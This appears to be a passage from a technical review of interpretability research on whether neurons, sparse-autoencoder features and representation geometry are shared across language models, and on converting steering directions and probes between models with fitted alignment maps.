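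Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled threshold, and a lower one would have given a higher count.

The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others detected text about medicine or a comma in the previous token. Neurons for single words were mostly in the first two layers, and a neuron's best match in another model tended to be at a similar depth.

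Universal neurons also seem fairly durable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan and colleagues, 2025) tracked them as five GPT-2 Small models trained. According to a summary in *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), over 80% persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000.

Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of a network's behaviour. Models that differ in architecture or data as well as seed would probably share even fewer neurons. But the low share of matching neurons doesn't show that the models learned different concepts, because a concept spread over many neurons could be present in every model without any individual neurons matching.

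### Comparing autoencoder features across models

Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are designed to learn features that each represent one concept. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that activate on the same tokens also have similar geometric relations in different models. They applied the following steps to one layer from each model.

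1. Run both models on the same text and record the activation of every SAE feature at every token.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their five top tokens, and pairs where several features have the same partner.
4. Compare the directions of the remaining features using two measures that rotation doesn't affect.

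One measure, SVCCA, keeps the main directions of variation in each set of features, finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best between the models, and averages those correlations. The other, RSA, calculates the distance between each pair of features within each model and checks whether the distances are ordered similarly in both models. RSA is stricter in one respect, because SVCCA can stretch some directions and shrink others to improve the fit.

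As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that a feature for March in one model might be paired with a feature for anger in the other, and recalculated the scores. At layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, but still far above the shuffled score of 0.0004. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer never did significantly better than chance.

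They then compared groups of features whose top tokens belonged to the same category. This table gives the SVCCA scores, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets. The Pythia scores are for layer 3 of the 70M model and layer 5 of the 160M model, and the Gemma scores are for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Concept group | Pythia | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
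| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

The countries group in Gemma was the only one that didn't score significantly higher than the shuffled pairs (p = 0.07). With only 21 features, the test may have had too little data. Small groups also get higher scores by chance. In Pythia, the shuffled average was 0.05 for the 228 features about time but 0.15 for the 24 about emotions. The high score for emotions therefore doesn't show that emotion features match better than time features.

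These scores cover only a minority of features, because the filters usually kept just 10% to 30% of pairs. Lan and colleagues therefore claim that similar subspaces exist, not that the full dictionaries match. They also found that a set of pairs could have an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03, so features in two models can respond to the same tokens even when the relations among those features differ between the models.

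### Two autoencoders can disagree about one model

When a feature in one model has no match in another, the models may have learned different things, or an SAE may have missed a feature that its model has. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much SAE features vary when the model stays the same. They trained several SAEs on one model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

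An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched encoder and decoder vectors separately and called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

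By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The absence of such a feature from an SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

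The model was the same every time, so this instability comes from the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the SAE training objective, which has many local optima. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a standard ReLU activation and a penalty on total activity were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred.

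This limits what SAEs can show about differences between models. If SAEs for two models share 25% of their features, and two SAEs for one of those models share only 30%, the models may differ very little. Matches are more informative than failures to match, since instability tends to hide shared features and rarely creates them. Matches can still be misleading if the SAEs have the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that all SAEs in the *Gemma Scope* collection began from the same seed, which may have inflated the matches an earlier study found between neighbouring layers.

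### What is stable in unstable autoencoders

Better training may reduce the instability. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that careful choices of architecture and training can produce highly consistent features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes regularizing the SAE's weights. Other researchers have tried tying features to examples in the data or combining several SAEs.

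In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to examine what the unstable features are. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none, and the average feature reappeared about 75% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 30% for Llama because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

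Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. The larger number roughly compensated for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features typically responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. These results are reassuring for common concepts, but a feature that matters for safety might be rare enough to be unstable.

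Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different SAEs often divide the same subspace in different ways. In the example of cat, car and cup, suppose one SAE uses A's three word vectors as its features and another uses B's. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no vector from one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector from the other, so every feature would count as missing at a threshold of 0.7.

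The evidence for this is suggestive. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their direction in one SAE worked almost as well on another, so these features come from a recognizable region. But by one measure, that region has about 60% as many dimensions as the full space, and any two subspaces that large would overlap considerably.

As a remedy, they pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. This makes SAEs easier to reproduce, which would help in comparing models. However, a feature can recur in every SAE without being a unit that the model itself uses.

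### Transformers and Mamba have similar features

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who measured concept energy, accounted for the instability in *Towards Universality* by measuring it alongside the difference between models. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention. Both were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer.

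The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features for every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most with its own over a million tokens. They then repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and in a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia model.

| Where they searched for the match | Average highest correlation |
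|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs alone lowered the average from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Changing the model's seed lowered it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by 0.02 more. Most of the shortfall in the Mamba figure therefore comes from the SAEs. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than 0.02, though, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so had twice as many candidates for each match.

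More than 30% of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple features that activate on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. They show less about what the models learned than the 30% figure suggests, because both models receive the same tokens, and a feature that only detects one token will activate almost identically in any model. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Features whose best match was below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

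Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between Pythia's MLP neurons and the nearest equivalent in Mamba, but autoencoder features from the two models did match. The matches were at similar relative depths, with a feature in layer *l* of Pythia's 12 layers usually matching one around layer 2*l* of Mamba's 24.

Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba performs the task of induction heads, which is to predict "B" after "A" if "A B" came earlier. In a transformer, an induction head relies on another head that passes information about each token to the next one. Mamba instead combines neighbouring tokens in a short convolution and stores the result in its running state, mainly at layer 17. It stores the pair one token after "B". The procedure is broadly the same in both models, though no part of one corresponds to a part of the other.

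### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If similar features have similar relations in different models, whole activation spaces might be converging too. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when one is trained on images and another on text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, because the hypothesis treats images and text as different shadows of the same world.

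"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. All three imply that better models should have more similar representations.

To compare a language model with a vision model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the *k* other pictures closest to it in the vision model and the *k* other captions closest to its own caption in the language model. The alignment score is

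mutual nearest neighbours = average over examples of (number of neighbours in both lists) / *k*.

Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker ones were.

The highest score between language and vision models was about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates strong alignment or large differences. The score compares each example's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, so 0.16 means that they shared about 1.6 neighbours on average. A later replication used 1,024 examples, for which unrelated models would share only about 0.1 neighbours at any given pair of layers. The similarity is therefore far above chance, but most neighbours still differ.

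Huh and colleagues also point out that models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. A picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. More detailed captions increased the alignment, as this explanation predicts.

### How much similarity arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can appear more similar simply because they are larger. Wider models can score higher because many similarity measures give unrelated activations a positive score, which grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. In the paper's replication, some models had eight times as many dimensions as there were examples. Deeper models can also score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the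 other and report the highest score, and more layers give more chances of a high score.

Their correction shuffles the examples, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. From many shuffles, they obtain a threshold that unrelated models would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold),

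or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 and a maximum of 1 becomes 0.14.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of examples at once. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which examples are neighbours, but not on an overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one without refuting it.

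*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and depend only on which examples are close, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the examples in each model by the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links the two networks share. It also uses versions of both the neighbour and tree measures that give a shared neighbour or link less weight the more its distance differs between the models.

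| What the measure compares | Does similarity still rise with capability after correction? |
|---|---|
| Which examples are near neighbours | Yes |
| Which links connect the whole set | Yes |
| Neighbours and their distances | Less and less as the distances must agree more closely |
| Links and their lengths | Less and less as the lengths must agree more closely |

These results suggest that the distinction between relations and exact distances matters more than the one between local and global structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They rank the possible criteria for agreement by strictness and point out that under the Platonic hypothesis models agree on the strictest, while the main evidence for it, shared neighbours, meets one of the weakest.

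The original trend also seems to extend to newer models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that more capable language models still align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative. But language and vision models still align much less with each other than with models of their own type. The increase in shared relations that supporters report is therefore real, but critics have shown that it falls far short of convergence to a single geometry.

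Even after correcting for shuffled examples, two language models might have similar activations for reasons other than learned features. They receive the same tokens and have similar architectures, which could make their activations similar before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Shuffling wouldn't reveal this, because it breaks the link between the inputs as well as any link between learned concepts. Comparisons of language models therefore need an untrained baseline too.

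Some critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that "the same representation" has no definite meaning until we specify which transformations, such as rotation or stretching, leave a representation the same. If every invertible linear transformation is allowed and there are at least as many dimensions as examples, almost any two sets of activations count as identical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that two models represent the same thing in the world.

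### Language models share relations between words

Similarity between language models matters more for moving findings between them than similarity between text and images. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 base models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. It measured how words relate to each other in a given context, and how each word's activation moves when the context changes.

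For most pairs of models that Hu and colleagues show, CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching relative depths, except for a modest drop near the final layers. They gave the same words to models of the same type and mainly asked how similar the models are. Their result doesn't contradict the weak corrected trend that Gröger and colleagues found, because that study compared language with vision and asked whether similarity rises with capability.

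To study the effect of context, they compared a word's activation in a neutral prompt with its activation in prompts about things such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. Context shifted different words in different directions, and the most important single direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation. A steering vector averaged over many words would miss most of these differences.

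They then tested whether the pattern of movement in one model predicts the pattern in another. With about 1,000 words, they measured the movements of 80% in the target model and predicted the rest as

predicted movement of a new word = weighted average of the known movements in the target model.

The weights for predicting how words move in another model come from Qwen2.5-7B. If "violin" and "cello" move similarly in Qwen, the movement of "cello" in Llama-3.1-8B gets a high weight in the prediction for "violin" in Llama. In Llama, Ministral and Gemma, the Qwen weights gave clearly better predictions than shuffled weights, both for how far words moved and for the direction specific to each word. But the method needs hundreds of measurements from the target model, and Qwen contributes only the similarities between words.

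Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, showed movement more similar to that in Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of 0.78). Model size was only weakly related to this similarity (0.31, not statistically significant). Hu and colleagues caution that better models may also have better training data. Some of the models were also not fully independent. The three Ministral models were made by pruning and distilling a larger Mistral model, and both Gemma 2 models learned partly by imitating a larger model. The high score that Lan and colleagues found between those two Gemma models is therefore weaker evidence that separately trained models learn the same features.

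To rule out simpler explanations, Hu and colleagues scrambled the contexts and, separately, compared the models with older word vectors based on which words occur together. Similarity was much lower in both cases, so the models share more than word statistics, but neither control measures how similar untrained models would have been.

### Why shared geometry doesn't give a shared address

The measures that detect shared geometry ignore addresses by design. Let *R* be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. CKA uses only the similarities between inputs, which are the entries of *RR*ᵀ. Renumbering the neurons or rotating the whole space replaces *R* with *RQ*, where *QQ*ᵀ is the identity matrix, and

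(*RQ*)(*RQ*)ᵀ = *RQQ*ᵀ*R*ᵀ = *RR*ᵀ.

The score is exactly the same after the change. Rotation doesn't affect distances or nearest neighbours either, so two models could score perfectly on all of these measures without having any matching neurons, as with the two models of cat, car and cup.

These studies offer some help in predicting where a feature will be in another model, but only its depth. Universal neurons, matched features in Mamba and relations between words all tended to appear at similar relative depths across models, which again gives a range of layers to search rather than a particular layer.

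High average similarity across hundreds of ordinary words is also weak evidence that two models represent any one concept the same way. They could relate nouns to each other in the same way but represent refusal differently, and the average would hardly change. Shared geometry does make it more plausible that a map fitted to both models' activations could convert a direction from one to the other.

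## Can a direction found in one model be converted for another?

A direction found in one model can often be converted for another if researchers first fit an alignment map between the two. Converted directions have steered larger models in the same family and models from other families. But conversion can fail for concepts that rarely appear in the texts used to fit the map, and one set of results follows from the algebra of the fit, so it would hold even if the two models had nothing in common.

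### How an alignment map works

Converting a direction usually takes five steps.

1. Run both models on the same texts and record the activations at one layer of each.
2. Pair the activations. If the models cut text into the same tokens, each token gives a pair. Otherwise, researchers can compare only the last token of each text, or match tokens by their position in characters, as *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) does.
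3. Find the matrix *A* and the offset *p* that minimize the sum over pairs of |*A* · source activation + *p* − target activation|².
4. Multiply the source model's direction by *A*.
5. Choose a layer and a strength in the target model, then test whether the converted direction works there.

Suppose each model has only two dimensions, and the target space is the source space turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees and doubled. Three texts might have these activations:

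| Text | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (−2, 4) |

The fit recovers the rule that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−2*y*, 2*x*). If the source model's direction for a concept is (1, 0), the right direction in the target is (0, 2). The converted direction has a cosine of 1 with the right direction, but (1, 0) copied unchanged has a cosine of 0, so steering with it would push the target at right angles to the concept.

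Suppose the texts vary only along the first axis, with source activations of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The fit still determines where the first axis goes, but a map could send (0, 1) to (−2, 0), (5, 5) or anywhere else and fit these texts perfectly. A common way to choose among these maps is to take the smallest matrix that fits, which sends (0, 1) to (0, 0) and so erases any concept on the second axis. Real models have thousands of axes, so the texts need to vary along the direction the researcher wants to convert.

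The offset *p* allows for a constant difference between the two models' activations. It should play no part in converting a difference of means, because it cancels:

(*A* · mean 1 + *p*) − (*A* · mean 2 + *p*) = *A* · (mean 1 − mean 2).

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) therefore use only the matrix to convert directions in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. But the formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) also adds *p* to the converted direction. If *p* were (3, 0) in the example, this formula would give (3, 2) instead of the correct (0, 2), and the cosine between them is only 0.55. Adding *p* is a harmless mistake only if *p* is short compared with the converted direction.

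### A rotation can work better than a closer fit

A general matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, but a method called orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. In the example, it would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), which has the right direction but half the right length. The wrong length hardly matters for steering, since researchers choose the strength separately. The restriction helps when the texts don't vary in every direction. If they vary only along the first axis, a rotation or reflection must send (0, 1) to either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so only the sign is unknown.

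*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared these options on models that each learned a different language. It tested whether a converted activation was closest to its true counterpart in the other model. Copying activations without a map succeeded 0.2% of the time, and using a rotation succeeded 88.7% of the time. A general linear map with an offset had a lower squared error than the rotation (0.44 against 0.69) but produced fewer correct matches. One likely reason is that minimizing squared error pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, which makes different texts harder to tell apart.

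Nonlinear maps are more flexible than linear ones, but *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) argues against using them because they can bend each region of the space separately and force a match between incompatible representations.

### Steering a larger model with a smaller model's direction

Bello and colleagues propose that a matrix and an offset relate the activation spaces of models with the same tokenizer and similar training data. They fitted such a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of general text. In one demonstration, a converted direction for dogs made the larger model continue an unrelated passage with text about a dog-catcher, fleas and a puppy's obedience trial.

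For a broader test, they converted directions for 13 multiple-choice tasks, such as whether the model expresses narcissism or prefers short-term rewards. They measured how strongly Gemma-2-9B favoured one answer over the other on each question, once with its own direction and once with the converted one. The average correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across tasks.

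These correlations exaggerate how well the conversion worked. Bello and colleagues calculated them across questions, separately for each steering strength. At a strength of zero, both sets of values come from the same unsteered model, so the correlation is exactly 1. At low strengths, most of the variation still comes from differences between questions, so even a random direction could produce a high correlation. They report no random-direction baseline for these tasks.

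Their other evidence for a shared space is weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map between the SAE dictionaries of the two models and found an error of about 114, far lower than for random matrices. But two unrelated dictionaries would give nearly the same error. The smaller model's dictionary has 16,384 features, and if each has length 1, as is usual, the error without any fit would be √16,384 = 128. The larger model's dictionary has 3,584 numbers per feature, so a fit can explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the variation by chance. That leaves an error of

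128 × √(1 − 0.22) ≈ 113.

The random matrices probably did worse because their entries were larger. A chance-level result isn't surprising, since the fit pairs features by index number and separately trained dictionaries have no shared numbering.

### A map fitted to the concept's own texts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025), Huang, Huang and colleagues converted directions for 11 concepts between models from different families, using the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. For seven of the concepts, they gave the model two answers to choose from and measured the probability of the one that expresses the concept. The table gives four examples.

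| Steering | Llama 2, willingness to be corrected | Llama 2, siding with other AIs | Llama 3.1, short-term rewards | Qwen2, short-term rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the converted direction | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
| None | 64% | 30% | 62% | 49% |
| Target's own direction | 91% | 75% | 91% | 68% |
| Converted, map from the same concept's texts | 91% | 75% | 89% | 68% |
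| Converted, map from another concept's texts | 84% | 80% | 87% | 55% |
| Copied without a map | 56% | 48% | 50% | n/a |
| Converted with a random map | 50% | 50% | 51% | 49% |

When the map between models was fitted on texts for the same concept, the converted direction almost exactly matched the target model's own. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that different models represent concepts in a shared way, but the algebra of the fit implies such a match even for models that share nothing.

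Each of these maps was fitted to the same texts used to compute the direction. There were 128 to 1,000 texts per concept, and the models' activations have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer activations than dimensions, a linear map can generally send every source activation exactly to the matching target activation. It then also sends the difference between the source averages to the difference between the target averages, which is the target's own direction.

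Suppose a text that expresses a concept has activations (1, 0) in the source model and (5, 2) in the target, and a text that doesn't has (0, 1) in the source and (1, 1) in the target. A map that fits both texts sends the source direction, (1, −1), to (4, 1), which is the target's own direction for the concept. The two would match even if the target's activations had been chosen at random.

The row for maps from another concept's texts is therefore the real test of transfer. Huang and colleagues report that such maps beat no steering in all but 17 of 216 cases. But their published scores cover 108 comparisons, and in 22 of those the maps did worse than no steering. Many of the shortfalls are small enough to be noise, and most come from a language model's ratings of free text, where steering generally had weaker effects. So conversion usually helped, but less often than the headline results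 suggest.

Even this test may be fairly easy for the seven multiple-choice concepts, because their texts share a format. Losses were larger for some emotions, including happiness. A language model rated the happiness of Llama 2's responses at 5.6 out of 10 without steering and 8.5 when Llama 2 was steered with its own direction. A direction converted from Qwen2 raised the rating to 9.2 when the map was fitted on texts about happiness, but only to 6.3 when it was fitted on texts about another concept.

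A score above the unsteered level isn't enough to show that a direction was converted successfully. The copied directions and random maps both pushed most scores towards 50%, as if the model were choosing at random. For siding with other AIs, this looked like an improvement, from 30% to about 50%. The random maps may also be an unfair control. The matrix comparisons in the paper imply that their entries had a standard deviation of 1, which would have made each vector about 60 times longer. A vector that long could break a model whatever its direction.

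### German converts and Greek doesn't

Chen and colleagues avoided this circularity by fitting their maps to general web text. They trained two maps at once, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back, and penalized round trips that didn't return the original activation. To find a direction for German, they took 100 passages from the European Parliament's proceedings in German and English and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two languages. They then steered Gemma 2 models on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language.

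The table gives the share of responses in the intended language. The last column uses the 2B model's direction in the 9B model.

| Language | 2B, own direction | 9B, own direction | 9B, converted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 42% | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

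Conversion failed most clearly for Greek, where each model's own direction worked but the converted one didn't. Languages more common in the web text generally converted better. We would expect this from the example where texts varied along only one axis, because English web pages contain little variation between English and Greek. Adding Greek text to the data for the map would test this explanation.

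Surprisingly, the converted French direction worked much better than the 9B model's own, as did the converted directions for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. A target model's own direction therefore doesn't always set an upper limit on how well a converted one can work. The usual method may have produced a poor direction or strength for these languages in the 9B model.

Chen and colleagues also converted directions for following formatting instructions, with weaker results. They computed these directions at the end of chat prompts, which contain special markers for the start and end of a turn. Since they had trained the map on ordinary web text, it may never have learned to convert the activations at these markers. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so their directions were noisy even before conversion.

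Probes were easier to transfer. Chen and colleagues converted activations from Pythia-160M into Pythia-70M's space and applied the smaller model's probe to them. On average across eight classification tasks, the probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. Probes limited to a few SAE features still did better than probes using random features on most tasks, but they usually had to be retrained for tasks about programming languages and human languages.

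### Converting a whole dictionary

The same pair of maps can convert an entire sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the smaller model to the larger one. One map converts the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, where the old SAE is applied, and the other converts the result back. Because both maps are linear apart from an offset, Chen and colleagues could fold them into the old SAE's weights to get an ordinary SAE for the larger model.

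The converted SAEs worked poorly without further training. In the Gemma pair, the share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 21% in the smaller model to 42% in the larger. In GPT-2, it rose from 11% to 39%, and in Pythia from 17% to 52%. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because features from a smaller space can't cover all the dimensions of a larger one. For example, Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584.

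A converted SAE was useful as a starting point for training, though. On Pythia-160M, training from it reached about 90% explained variation with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps.

Chen and colleagues found that features that depended on a sentence's structure converted more reliably than features that depended on its meaning. They rewrote sentences to change the meaning but keep the structure, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly converted well. Features that depended on meaning tended to convert either very well or very badly, so a map with a good average score could still convert a particular concept badly.

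### One labelled space for many models

*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a single labelled dictionary, a *Gemma Scope* SAE for Gemma-2-2B, as a reference for other models. It has 16,384 features, each with a description such as "Chess-related terminology and figures." To connect a new model, Puri and colleagues ran it and Gemma on 500,000 sentences of general text. They recorded only each feature's highest activation in each sentence, so they didn't need to match tokens. They then fitted a map between the two models, chose features by their descriptions and converted them into a direction for the new model.

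This worked across model families. The table shows how well they could steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards ten concepts, such as gardening and video games. For this comparison, they computed each concept's direction from the same generated sentences in both models. A score of 0 means no more text about the concept than without steering, and 100 means all of the text expressed it. Each score is from the best of several steering strengths.

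| Llama layer | Own direction | Converted by rotation | Converted by linear regression | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

These results are stronger evidence for transfer than the near-perfect matches Huang and colleagues found, because Puri and colleagues fitted the map to general text and included random directions. The converted directions trailed Llama's own by 5.6 points on average, but by more than 14 points at layer 19, where Llama's own directions worked best. A developer who steers at the best layer would therefore lose more than the average gap.

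Puri and colleagues also used sentences about a known Llama neuron's concept to search for that neuron through the Gemma dictionary, and the results depended heavily on the choice of map. They scored each search as 1 if the right neuron came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. The rotation averaged 0.97. Linear regression averaged 0.85 with 10,000 sentences but 0.03 with 500,000. Low error is probably the wrong goal for a map if more data makes it worse at finding concepts. The search ranked only 454 neurons with reliable descriptions, so the rotation's score may not hold for a search over all the neurons in a layer.

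### Which layers correspond to which

Most methods connect one layer in one model to one layer in the other, and researchers choose the pair in different ways. Chen and colleagues tried every layer of the larger model and chose the one whose activations correlated best with the smaller model's. This paired layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B, both a little over three-quarters of the way up. Bello and colleagues say they matched relative depth, but their maps connect layer 20 to layer 20, which is only about halfway up the larger model.

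In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) let the data determine the correspondence. Their method, MATCHA, estimates the activation at each target layer as

*F*(sum over source layers of weight × activation at that layer).

The weights for each target layer add up to 1 and depend on the prompt. *F*, a conversion shared by all layers, consists of a matrix and a small neural network. Each of the 42 ordered pairs among seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models has its own map, trained using about 1,000 conversations and only the last token of each prompt.

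The learned weights mostly matched layers at similar relative depths. But each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers, and the pattern curved away from equal relative depth when the models had different numbers of layers. Pairs that included Gemma had a less clear pattern and worse conversions.

Learning the weights improved the results. When Sudakov and colleagues converted activations from smaller models to larger ones, the real activation nearest to the converted one belonged to the right prompt 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that used one layer at the same relative depth. The gains were largest when the two models came from different families.

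This doesn't show that several layers in one model do the job of a single layer in another. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so averaging them may just reduce noise. Sudakov and colleagues also found that conversion got much worse when they kept only the highest-weighted source layer, but they removed the other layers after training, when *F* had already adapted to the full mixture. The version that used relative depth from the start is a fairer comparison, and it did reasonably well.

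They also tested whether a probe trained on one model could detect another model's hallucinations on trivia questions. The table gives the probability that the probe ranks a hallucinated answer above a correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Conversion | MATCHA | One layer at the same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Between models of similar size | 0.683 | 0.646 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.658 | 0.654 |
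| Smaller to larger | 0.693 | 0.664 |

The probes transferred, but weakly, and the advantage of learned layers almost disappears when converting from a larger model to a smaller one. The scores may also partly reflect how hard the questions are. Both models will probably get a question about an obscure footballer wrong, so a probe that recognizes hard questions would seem to transfer without detecting anything specific to the second model. Looking at questions that only one of the models gets right would help separate these explanations.

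### Shared concepts or a flexible map?

A successful conversion is weak evidence that two models share concepts if the map between them is flexible enough to succeed even when they don't. Model stitching feeds one network's converted activations into the later layers of another. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched small image classifiers together and got high accuracy even when they connected a late layer of one to a much earlier layer of the other. They suggest that the map had learned to produce activations that differed from the receiving layer's usual input but led to the same answers. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) also warns that a successful map doesn't mean that two networks perform a task in the same way.

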